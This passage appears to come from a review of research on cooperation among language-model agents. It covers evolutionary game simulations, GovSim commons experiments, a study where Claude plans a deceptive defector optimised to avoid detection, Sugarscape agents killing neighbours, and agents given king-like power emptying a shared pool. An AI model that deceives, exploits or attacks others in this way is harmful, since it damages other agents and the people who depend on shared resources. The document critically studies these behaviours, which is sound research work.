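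With both noise and an aggressive majority, aggressive agents beat the 67% baseline in three combinations of model and prompt, although Zúñiga Bolívar mentions only two in the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 77% and 73% with two of the prompts, clearly more than chance would explain. The third result, 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, could be sampling error.

The new results confirm the main finding of Willis and colleagues, that aggressive strategies usually do worse than cooperative ones in this game. They also confirm that self-criticism makes aggressive strategies more successful. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, self-criticism raised the share of aggressive takeovers from 12% to 59% when populations began with an aggressive majority and the game had no noise.

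But the rewritten "aggressive" strategies were also less aggressive. When Claude's original ones met each other, they never cooperated and earned 1 point per round, while the rewritten ones earned 2.43. A population taken over by the rewritten strategies would therefore lose much less than one full of constant defectors. Counting takeovers by attitude doesn't show this difference.

The OpenAI results have changed most since the original study. With a direct request, an aggressive majority and no noise, aggressive agents won 66% of runs with ChatGPT-4o and 22% with GPT-5.4 Mini. With Claude, the share fell from 36% to 12%. Willis and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was fragile under noise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks less fragile, but Zúñiga Bolívar notes that the improvement is not statistically significant.

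Comparisons between the two studies need some caution. Zúñiga Bolívar had each company's model turn its own strategies into code, so a difference in aggression could partly be a difference in programming. The 500 runs also reuse the same strategies, so they measure accurately how those strategies fare, but another 75 from the same model might do better or worse.

For the same reasons, the study only weakly supports its conclusion that the provider best predicts the outcome. Among the four models, given a direct request and an equal start, the only statistically significant differences were between Gemini 3.1 Pro and each of the others, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also a Google model. The simulations also never mixed models, so they cannot show whether Gemini agents would displace Claude or GPT agents. Zúñiga Bolívar notes an apparent conflict with a later study by Willis and other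 colleagues, in which newer models made outcomes worse in populations of hundreds of agents.

### Agents that read each other's programs

Retaliation works only if there is a later round, but agents that can read each other's code may be able to protect cooperation even in a game played once. Suppose two agents each submit a program that cooperates if the other's program is identical and defects otherwise. Both cooperate and earn 3 points each. If one agent submits a different program instead, the other's program defects and the agent that switched earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Game theorists call this pair of programs a program equilibrium.

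Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested what happens when language models write the programs. They gave copies of one model, Kimi K2, three different goals:

- Payoff maximisers try only to get the highest score.
- Cooperative payoff maximisers also want a high score but must not deceive or exploit the other agent.
- Deceptive payoff maximisers may mislead the other agent where this helps, including through the way their code is written.

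Two agents wrote programs that played ten rounds against each other, and then revised them, ten times in all. Each program received its opponent's code as input. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid where red and blue coins appear. A player gains a point by collecting a coin of its own colour and loses two when the opponent takes one of its coins, so a player cooperates by leaving the other's coins alone.

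Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner averaged the scores for each pairing of agent types and used the replicator equation to calculate which types would spread. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every mixed starting population, eliminating both the cooperative and the deceptive agents. The prisoner's dilemma had two stable outcomes, with either all agents cooperative or all deceptive. The starting mix determines which outcome the population reaches, as it does with tit-for-tat and constant defection.

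Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often than the other types did, but scored little better than those opponents. In the Coin Game, cooperative agents earned less than payoff maximisers despite having a rule against exploitation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to program, while the Coin Game requires reasoning about positions and movements.

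Reading opponents' code may have contributed little to either result. The programs analysed that code most in the first of the ten versions and much less afterwards, when the agents had seen how their opponents played and could adapt their next program accordingly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and moved towards variants of tit-for-tat, which needs no access to code. The replicator calculation also used fixed average scores, so agents could not write new programs in response to a changing population.

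### Reputation in the donor game

An agent that never meets the same partner twice cannot use tit-for-tat, but it can refuse to help agents that have treated others badly. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment in this setting, using language models that are now several generations old.

The agents played the donor game, in which one agent decides how much of its resources to give to another, and the recipient gets twice that amount. The group would become richest if every donor gave everything in every round, but each agent keeps more of its own resources by giving nothing. Before deciding, a donor learned how much the recipient had given in the previous round and how the recipient's partner in that round had behaved before then, up to three steps back.

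Suppose donors in such games help only recipients with a good record, and let *q* be the probability that a donor knows the record. In theory, this policy resists agents that never give if *q* times the benefit to the recipient exceeds the cost to the donor. Each gift doubles in value here, so *q* must be more than one half. But the policy is vulnerable to agents that give to everyone. They do equally well while all others are generous, and if they become common, agents that give nothing can return.

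Vallinder and Hughes ran five simulations per model, each with ten generations of twelve agents based on the same model. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell with GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable trend, and several of its runs improved before cooperation collapsed.

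Even with Claude, cooperation rose sharply in only three of the five runs. In the first generation, agents in these runs gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. The starting mix may again determine the outcome, though five runs are too few to locate a threshold.

In a second version, donors could spend some of their wealth to destroy twice as much of a recipient's. Claude agents rarely used this option and became richer on average than without it. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. The option to punish can therefore make a group worse off if agents use it too freely.

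Vallinder and Hughes could not tell how much of the trend came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Much of the change may therefore belong in the transmission term of the Price equation. Pilgrim and colleagues say they added a neutral condition to their own market because of this problem. Vallinder and Hughes had no such condition, so the opposite trends of Claude and GPT-4o may reflect only how each model rewrites advice.

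### Familiar games and artificial selection

Tit-for-tat became famous around 1980, when it beat more elaborate programs in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Language models have been trained on text about it, so an agent that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma may be following textbook advice. The models seemed to recognise the game even when Willis and colleagues described it as a diplomatic or commercial situation, without the language of game theory.

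Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory cannot explain their results, because the models faced unfamiliar opponents and uncertain endings, and developed different styles despite presumably having read the same literature. This is good evidence against simple recitation, but weaker evidence about how the models would act in a real negotiation that doesn't look like a textbook game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also showed that models can analyse strategies without recognising their names. They replaced all the names in 239 programs with random strings, then asked models whether each program would keep cooperating with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original code.

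The Coin Game was the game in which the cooperative agents died out. Lack of familiarity may explain this, since the game has no standard solution as well known as tit-for-tat. But the game is also harder to program, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

Instructions can matter as much as the model. The researchers told agents to be aggressive, deceptive or cooperative, or to maximise their own score, and few people would give a working assistant such an instruction without further context. Context can also change what a model is willing to do. When Willis and colleagues first described a scientific collaboration in which researchers could hide their findings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy. It stopped refusing when they changed the scenario to commercial engineering. Their results therefore show what happens once a model has agreed to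 be aggressive, but not how often it would refuse.

The experimenters also chose how strongly success would affect copying. In the Moran process, a strategy that scores 20% above average is 20% more likely than an average one to be copied. Payne and Alloui-Cros squared the relative score, which gives the same strategy 44% more copies than an average one. In the donor game, only the top half of agents survived, however small their lead over the rest. None of these rules is based on data about how companies copy their agents, so the number of generations a strategy needs to take over in a simulation does not predict how long it would take in a market.

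In all these experiments, the experimenters also set in advance who would play whom and for how long. An exploited agent could retaliate, but it could not leave and deal with another agent. In a market where customers and trading partners can leave, exploitation would also reduce the chance of another round, so *w* would depend on the agents' behaviour.

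## How self-interested agents exhaust shared resources

An agent that repeatedly meets one partner can answer a defection by defecting against that partner alone. In a group that shares a resource, an agent that retaliates by taking more also hurts the members that held back. After the work on two-player games, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this harder case in groups of up to 256 agents. One of its examples, AI assistants overloading a shared service, is the same problem as the ten agents on one server.

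### Why a larger group gives less reason to contribute

One of their games is the public goods game. In each round, every player has one unit and either keeps it or puts it into a common fund. The fund doubles, and all *n* players get an equal share, whether or not they contributed:

payoff = 2 × (number of contributors) ÷ *n*, plus 1 for a player that kept its unit

A contributor therefore gets back only 2/*n* of the unit it puts in. The table applies the formula to two group sizes.

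| | Group of 4 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's payoff if all contribute | 2 | 2 |
| Each player's payoff if nobody contributes | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff of a single player that keeps its unit while all others contribute | 2.50 | 2.97 |
| What a contributor gets back from its own unit | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Net cost of contributing | 0.50 | 0.97 |

Full cooperation is worth the same in both groups, but contributing costs the individual almost twice as much in the larger one.

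In a repeated game, contributing can still benefit a player if it leads others to contribute later. In the group of four, one extra contribution by another player returns 0.50, enough to offset the contributor's loss. In the group of 64, it would take 31 extra contributions. Threatening to stop contributing is also less effective in the large group, because a player that stops reduces each other player's payoff by only 0.03 per round, compared with 0.50 in the small group.

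### Two more games

In the collective risk game, each player can contribute one unit towards preventing a disaster. If at least half the group contributes, everyone receives 2 points. Otherwise, the players have only the units they kept. The group does best when exactly half of it contributes, because further contributions don't increase the reward.

In the common-pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows. Each player can hold back or take twice as much. If everyone holds back, the stock regrows fully from the half that remains. If everyone takes the larger amount, they empty the stock in one round and it never recovers. Under the game's growth rule, the stock shrinks towards zero unless more than two-thirds of the players hold back.

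Group size also affects how much a player gains by taking more. Suppose one player always takes the larger amount and all the others always hold back. Over a 20-round game, that player would earn about 46 points in a group of four and 79 in a group of 64, compared with 40 for holding back. In the small group it runs down the stock it depends on, but in the large group it makes little difference.

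### 512 users who copy what pays

Willis and colleagues asked six language models to describe strategies for these games and then turned the descriptions into programs. For each model, they collected up to 512 strategies with a "collective" attitude and as many with an "exploitative" one. They did not define these words for the models. The programs could not communicate during play.

The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that ran one of these programs. The users started evenly divided among the twelve combinations of model and attitude. In each generation, the simulation drew random groups of 4 or 64 until every assistant had played four games. The 64 users with the highest payoffs kept their assistants. Each of the other 448 copied another user's combination, and was more likely to copy a user whose assistant had earned more. In 10% of cases, the copied combination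 then mutated into a different one. Every user who copied received a new program from the set for their combination, so they did not inherit a particular strategy. This is imitation, since users change their assistants' settings after seeing what works for others.

A run ended when one combination reached 75% of the population, or after 200 generations. The table shows which combination was most common at the end of 100 runs. In the last column, 0% is the lowest possible average payoff and 100% is the highest.

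| Game | Group size | Most common combination (number of runs) | Welfare achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | Claude, exploitative (100) | 20% |
| Public goods | 64 | Claude, exploitative (100) | 12% |
| Collective risk | 4 | Claude, exploitative (50); GPT, exploitative (50) | 52% |
| Collective risk | 64 | Claude, exploitative (100) | 20% |
| Common pool | 4 | Gemini, collective (91); GPT, collective (8); DeepSeek, collective (1) | 73% |
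| Common pool | 64 | Claude, exploitative (98); Gemini, exploitative (2) | 5% |

The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5 Mini and DeepSeek R1. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B never came first. In the public goods game with groups of 64, Claude's exploitative combination reached a 75% share in every run, after 14 generations on average. In most other settings, few or no runs reached that level, so the leading combination had not taken over.

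Claude's exploitative programs were very similar to each other and almost always defected. When they played the public goods game only among themselves, they earned the lowest possible payoff. Like defectors in the prisoner's dilemma, they spread because other agents contributed and they did not.

Collective attitudes won only in the common-pool game with groups of four. Willis and colleagues suggest that random grouping helped. When half of all users have a collective assistant, about one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of such assistants, while a random group of 64 almost never does. The all-collective groups preserve their stock, earn far more than the others, and attract imitators.

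In a revised version of the study, the researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, using four different words for each attitude. They also changed the imitation rule so that users compared payoffs and were more likely to copy when the gap was large. With 16 games per generation, increasing the group size from 4 to 64 raised the share of selfish assistants from 60% to 90% in the public goods game and from 46% to 80% in the common-pool game. But Claude no longer led the public goods game in large groups, where selfish GPT assistants made up 66% of the population and selfish Claude assistants made up 6%. The effect of group size therefore looks more robust than any ranking of companies.

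The revision also includes a case where selfish assistants did little damage. In the common-pool game with groups of four, selfish Gemini assistants made up 87% of the population under the strongest selection pressure, but welfare still reached 94%. Gemini's selfish programs were far more likely than the others to cooperate in the first round, when taking too much does the most lasting harm.

Both versions assume that users can see what other people's assistants earn and can switch freely. Willis and colleagues point out that this leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, either of which would slow the spread of a profitable attitude.

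### Whether newer models do worse

The February 2026 version reports that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. The clearest example is the common-pool game, where groups of Claude, Gemini or GPT agents ended close to the worst possible payoff unless most of them had a collective attitude. When few agents had that attitude, the older Llama and Mistral models did better.

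This comparison is weak evidence about age, because each company contributed a single model and the models also differ in size and training. Mistral's populations suffered less from the instruction to exploit others because it hardly changed what Mistral's programs did. Willis and colleagues measured the difference between each model's collective and exploitative programs, relative to the variation within each set. In the public goods game, the figure was 1.4 for Claude and 0.1 for Mistral. The revised version covers only recent models, so it can't be used to repeat the comparison.

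Willis and colleagues connect the pattern to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They cite *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which reports that such models "become free-riders in public goods games". But DeepSeek R1 is also a reasoning model, and it was the most robust of the six in the public goods game, with good payoffs even when every agent had an exploitative attitude. So reasoning training alone can't explain the difference.

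### GovSim and its replications

Earlier experiments had suggested that stronger models look after shared resources better. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity. The group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent, indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses for good. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics. The instructions encourage neither greed nor cooperation.

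GPT-4o sustained the shared resource for all twelve months in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. With smaller models such as Llama-3-8B, the resource never lasted beyond the first month. The successful models overused the resource 22% more when they could not talk to each other. When a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%.

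Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing scenario and got the same pattern of successes and failures. Among models that the original study had not covered, DeepSeek-V3 lasted all twelve months with almost the maximum catch, while GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month. They also mixed these two models:

| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Average months survived |
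|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 5 | 1.0 |

GPT-4o-mini agents took too much in the first month but cut their catch once DeepSeek agents explained the problem. The agents could talk only after the first harvest, so the explanation came too late when several agents had overfished. The DeepSeek agents sometimes saved the lake by taking less than their share to make up for the others.

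Model size has become less important since GovSim appeared. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) found that models with reasoning training did better in GovSim than general-purpose models of similar size. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) showed that a reasoning model with only 14 billion parameters could sustain the resource. These results seem to contradict the claim that reasoning makes models free-ride.

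### One defector among four agents

GovSim's main runs contain no deliberate defector. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, added one to groups of four, all with equal access to the resource. They distinguish six kinds of uncooperative behaviour:

| Behaviour | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Greedy exploitation | Takes more than its fair share |
| Strategic deception | Promises restraint while planning to defect |
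| Threat | Demands a large share and threatens worse if others resist |
| Punishment | Harms rule-breakers or competitors, even at a cost to itself |
| First-mover advantage | Takes early, so that the others must accept what is left |
| Panic buying | Takes too much because it fears that others are about to |

These behaviors are not all equally selfish. An agent that panic-buys might have held back if it had trusted the others, and punishment can also protect a resource.

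To produce a behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five plans for the defector, each setting out how much to catch and what message to send each month. It rejected plans that did not fit the behaviour or broke the simulation's rules. It scored the rest on how well they matched the behaviour, how much they would earn, how hard they were to detect and how persuasive their messages were. The highest-scoring plan became the defector's instructions, and Claude revised the plan for the remaining months as the conversation developed. Human annotators recognised the intended behaviour in 29 of 30 sample runs.

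This preparation made the defector more destructive. The groups were scored on an index of group health that combines survival, catch, equality and overuse. They scored about 16% of the cooperative level when the defector used the full procedure, compared with about 51% when it followed a single plan without checks or revisions.

| Model | Average months survived, all cooperative | Average months survived, one defector |
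|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last column averages over all six behaviours. According to the paper's abstract, cooperative agents were perfectly stable, but this was true only of the two GPT models. Mistral 7B ruined the resource just as quickly without a defector as with one.

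Greedy agents and first movers caused the fastest collapses. Collapse took longer with deceptive agents and longest with punishers, because punishers overfished only after another agent had broken a limit. One greedy plan was to take 25 tons every month. If the other three agents each kept taking 10 tons, the average catch in the cooperative GPT groups, the four would take 55 tons a month, 5 more than a full lake can replace. The fish left after each harvest double, so the shortfall doubles too. The stock at the start of each month would fall from 100 tons to 90, 70 and 30, and the fourth harvest would empty the lake, while a cooperative group would still be fishing after a year.

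The greedy agent in this calculation would catch at most 100 tons, less than the 120 it could have caught by cooperating for twelve months. After three months, however, it has 75 tons and each of the others has 30. If the most successful agents are copied at that point, greed spreads even though it yields a smaller catch in the long run. Greed can also yield a larger catch over the whole year if the others cut their monthly catches to under 7 tons each from the second month. That could save the lake and let the greedy agent keep taking 25 tons a month.

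The greedy exploitation prompt was an instruction to deplete the resource as quickly as possible. The experiment therefore measures how much damage a determined defector can do, but it doesn't estimate how often agents would defect without such an instruction.

### Telling mistakes from exploitation

GovSim and the study of hundreds of agents reward different abilities. An agent that starts overfishing in GovSim usually ends up worse off within months, so even a selfish agent benefits from understanding how the lake regrows, which gives stronger models an advantage. In a single round of the public goods game, a selfish agent always earns more by keeping its unit, so understanding the game better can make it defect more consistently. GovSim also has only five agents, and they can talk to each other.

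Claude Haiku 4.5's results in the common-pool game are the best evidence that instructions matter. It was the only model that achieved the highest possible payoff at every group size when all its agents had a collective attitude, but its payoff was close to the lowest when most of them had an exploitative one. Lack of ability does not explain the collapse, because the model could clearly write programs that preserved the stock. Its greater ability helped when the agents were collective but did harm when most were exploitative.

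Several kinds of evidence suggest that many failures in GovSim were mistakes. Piatti and colleagues asked the models to calculate how much a group could take without shrinking the stock, a question where a wrong answer brings no benefit. Accuracy on this question accounted for 76% of the variation in survival time between models. But stronger models do better on most tests, so this correlation does not prove that poor arithmetic caused the collapses.

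A hint provides a more direct test. Piatti and colleagues told agents how much each could take before the resource would decrease if everyone did the same. The hint extended survival by four months on average. In the replication by Curvo and colleagues, it increased GPT-4o-mini's survival from one month to twelve, with no overuse. An agent that was knowingly overfishing would already have had this information. The hint might also have worked as a moral appeal, since it prompts agents to imagine everyone doing the same, but Silverio et al. found that most of the improvement came from the numbers.

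Arithmetic doesn't fully explain the collapse either. Curvo and colleagues recast the fishing game as a shared house in which agents had to clear away rubbish, but kept the underlying mathematics the same. Most of the models that had emptied the lake kept the house habitable for the full twelve months. They often discussed taking turns, as people do with household chores, an idea that had never come up in the fishing game.

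Agents' statements about their motives are harder to interpret. After catching 20 tons, one GPT-4o-mini agent said that it had hoped to get ahead and now realised that the lake would not recover if everyone did this. This account describes both greed and poor foresight. The agent also gave it in reply to criticism, so it could be an excuse.

Programs allow a better check because researchers can run them against every possible history of play. In the revised study by Willis and colleagues, the selfish programs of all three models almost always defected in the last round, when no one could respond. These programs cooperate only while doing so can influence others, and misunderstanding the game would not produce defections at that point.

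Payoffs alone can also mislead in the other direction. In the collective risk game, GPT 5 Mini did extremely badly in groups of 16 or more. Some of its programs followed a rota, for example with even-numbered players contributing in even-numbered rounds, although the instructions said that players could not rely on such schedules. When the other players failed to keep to a rota they knew nothing about, these programs defected to punish them.

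## Reproduction, attack and unequal power in simulated worlds

In the commons games, agents could do damage only by taking too much. Some other simulations let an agent kill a neighbour for its energy, and others give one agent more power than the rest. These experiments are closer to what people fear from dominance-seeking agents, but they also resemble survival stories, which makes it harder to tell why a language model acted as it did.

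### A grid with food, offspring and killing

Sugarscape is a simulation from the 1990s in which simple programs move around a grid and compete for resources. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, replaced the programs with language models on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move one cell and 1 to stay put. It gained 50 units by stepping onto an energy source, could use 150 to create an offspring, and died when its energy ran out. It saw only nearby cells and kept notes from its last three steps.

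The system prompt explained these rules and added that agents could also share energy with others nearby or "attack and kill other agents" to take their energy. It gave no goal or instruction to survive, reproduce or compete, but it included a warning that agents would die without energy. Each turn, agents also saw a list of their descendants and of any agents that had attacked them, and had to describe their "thoughts and feelings".

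Masumori and Ikegami switched off attacking and sharing to study reproduction alone. They used only GPT-4o-mini, because running a growing population of agents was expensive. With plenty of food, the population grew exponentially for 200 steps and few agents died. Most reproduced soon after reaching 150 units, while others built up larger reserves first.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the agents had an intrinsic drive to reproduce. But reproduction was one of six listed actions, so an agent with enough energy that chose at random would have picked it once every six turns on average. The study did not compare reproduction with this random baseline. Surplus energy also had no other use in this version. The result shows that agents can multiply without being told to, but it is weak evidence of a drive.

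In the next experiment, agents could again share and attack, and they could reproduce only while there were fewer than 60 of them. Masumori and Ikegami describe the differences between models over 1,000 steps without giving exact rates. GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared less when it attacked more. GPT-4.1-mini often tried to reproduce, rarely shared and never attacked.

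The limit of 60 agents gave killing a second advantage, because no agent in a full world could reproduce until another had died. The prompt included this limit. Masumori and Ikegami do not report whether attackers left more descendants, so the experiment cannot show whether selection would have favoured killing.

### Two agents and no food

The most widely cited result comes from trials with two neighbouring agents that had 20 units of energy each and no energy source. Masumori and Ikegami ran these trials both with the usual prompt and with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added to it. The table shows the proportion of trials with attacks and with sharing.

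| Model | Attacks | Sharing | Attacks, "game" added | Sharing, "game" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

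The percentages and their reported spread fit six trials per cell, so 83% would mean five trials out of six. The paper's abstract says that attack rates exceeded 80% in "the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that level. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive.

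They are also weak evidence about how aggression depends on scarcity. GPT-4o attacked only occasionally in the larger population, but that world differed from the two-agent trials in the number of agents as well as in the amount of food. Killing also helped an agent survive much longer in these trials. An agent that stood still could last about 20 steps on its own energy, or about 40 if it immediately killed its neighbour. The prompt mentioned no downside to attacking, and an agent could attack and move in the same turn.

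Another experiment tested whether agents would risk their survival to complete a task. They had 20 steps to fetch treasure, and in one version they had to cross poison that, according to the prompt, would soon kill them. With a safe path, every model except GPT-4o-mini complied in all trials. With the poison, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied in all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so even though it had attacked its neighbour in half of the trials without food.

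### When thinking uses up energy

In Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, agents paid for every token they generated, as in the simulated market where one lineage took over. Here, however, they could not reproduce. The cost of a model call was:

energy = 0.015 × tokens × √(model size)

An agent of size 4 therefore used 30 units of energy for 1,000 tokens, and one of size 9 used 45. Agents earned 200, 500 or 800 units for correctly answering easy, medium or hard exam questions, called jobs. If several agents solved the same job, they split the reward. An agent that ran out of energy stayed inactive until another agent donated some.

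Each society had five agents, each running on a different small open model: Gemma4-E4B, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Unlike Masumori and Ikegami, Hansen and colleagues told the agents that survival was their primary motivation. They also told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's total energy. They ran each version five times, for up to 30 rounds per run.

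| Model | Rounds active, own energy | Rounds active, group energy | Share of actions that were donations, group energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

Agents with an individual goal never donated energy. Agents with a shared goal donated mostly to the two larger models, which wrote more and ran out of energy first. Some donors ran out of energy as a result, so they were not putting their own survival first, even though the prompt called survival their main motivation.

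The donations did not help the group much. The five agents were active for a combined total of about 109 rounds with individual goals and 112 with the shared goal, out of a possible 150. With the shared goal, every agent used more energy than it earned from jobs. The agents kept reviving the members that used energy least efficiently, so the donations may have worked against the goal of maximising the group's energy.

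Halving the number of jobs from twelve to six per round did not cause a general collapse. With individual goals, the three smaller models still stayed active throughout and never donated. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a shorter list of jobs may have taken less reasoning to process, which partly made up for the lost opportunities.

In a separate version with the usual twelve jobs, agents could pay 10 units to make one job worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times in total, and only when it had an individual goal. Sabotage used the agent's whole turn and earned it nothing, so agents may have refrained because it was unprofitable rather than out of goodwill. Hansen and colleagues did not combine sabotage with job scarcity, which might have made it more attractive.

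Subtler selfishness was more common. Before acting, agents could recommend jobs to each other. Those with individual goals more often recommended the same job to several others while avoiding it themselves, which would force the others to split the reward. Some also asked for donations. Unlike sabotage, these messages did not use up a turn.

### Raising the cost of staying alive

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied pressure more systematically in a world called the Survival Arena. Sixteen agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gathered food on a 9-by-9 grid. They could also trade, rest, train or attack an agent in the same cell. The main series varied only the upkeep, which is the amount of food each agent had to consume per turn.

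The title refers to a law from psychology that performance is best at a medium level of stress. Pasichnyk reports the same pattern for cooperation, because successful trades peaked at an upkeep of 5. The table's second column is calculated from the food supply of 24 units per turn, and its last column from the reported counts.

| Upkeep | Agents the food could sustain | Successful trades | Attacks | Attacks, share of actions | Successful trades, share of actions |
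|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0 | 11 | 76 | 12% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 12 | 63 | 12% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 4.8 | 29 | 61 | 15% | 6.9% |
| 6 | 4.0 | 16 | 39 | 13% | 5.2% |
| 7 | 3.4 | 8 | 19 | 9% | 4.0% |

The number of attacks fell as upkeep rose, mainly because agents died sooner and had fewer turns. Attacks changed much less as a share of all actions. Food was scarce even at the lowest upkeep, where it could sustain only twelve of the sixteen agents, so the series compares only degrees of scarcity.

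The peak in trading is also uncertain. Pasichnyk ran each upkeep level only once in this series, apart from a second run at 2, which produced 12 trades. Earlier runs at the same upkeep, with the same number of food and token sources, produced 0, 4 and 37 trades. Those runs used an earlier version of the program, so they are not exact repeats, but their wide range makes it hard to conclude much from one run with 29 trades.

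In another run, upkeep was low, at 2, and agents could reproduce. Eight "providers" could propose to eight "choosers", who accepted or refused. The agents tried to reproduce 17 times, had three offspring and never attacked. Pasichnyk concludes that competition for mates eliminated aggression. However, this run also used a smaller grid, a newer version of the program and a new option to send messages. Any of these changes could explain the lack of attacks, and so could chance, since there was only one run.

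Across the three worlds, scarcity had no consistent effect on aggression. The consequences of attacking also differed. On the Sugarscape grid, killing gave the attacker energy with no stated penalty. In the Survival Arena, an attack used up a token and a turn, and in the Energy Society, agents that committed sabotage used energy and gave up the chance to earn some.

### What agents do with power they are given

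In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent more power than the others and observed how it used that power. Four agents shared a pool of $120 for up to twelve monthly rounds. After each round, the remaining money doubled, up to $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 was left. An agent's payoff for each round was a third of what it took plus a quarter of what remained.

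Borah compared four versions of the game:

- Four equal citizens each take up to $30 at the same time.
- A boss chooses after three workers and sees what they took, but can take no more than $30.
- A king also chooses last and can take everything the three peasants have left.
- A king can also announce a false value for the pool before the peasants choose.

All agents in a group ran on the same model. Each of eleven models played each version five times. With equal citizens, 52 of the 55 runs lasted all twelve rounds. That number fell to 36 with a boss, 15 with a king and 7 with a king who could lie.

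| Model | Share of the remaining pool taken by boss | Share taken by king | Rounds survived with citizens | With boss | With king |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 30% | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 35% | 15% | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | 26% | 12.0 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| o3 | 18% | 42% | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 | 37% | 38% | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36% | 40% | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
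| Grok 4.1 Fast | 42% | 48% | 12.0 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| o4-mini | 36% | 90% | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 96% | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 100% | 12.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 35% | 100% | 12.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 |

Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3 27B preserved the pool in every run as bosses but emptied it in the first round as kings, so the cap had preserved it, not the models' own restraint.

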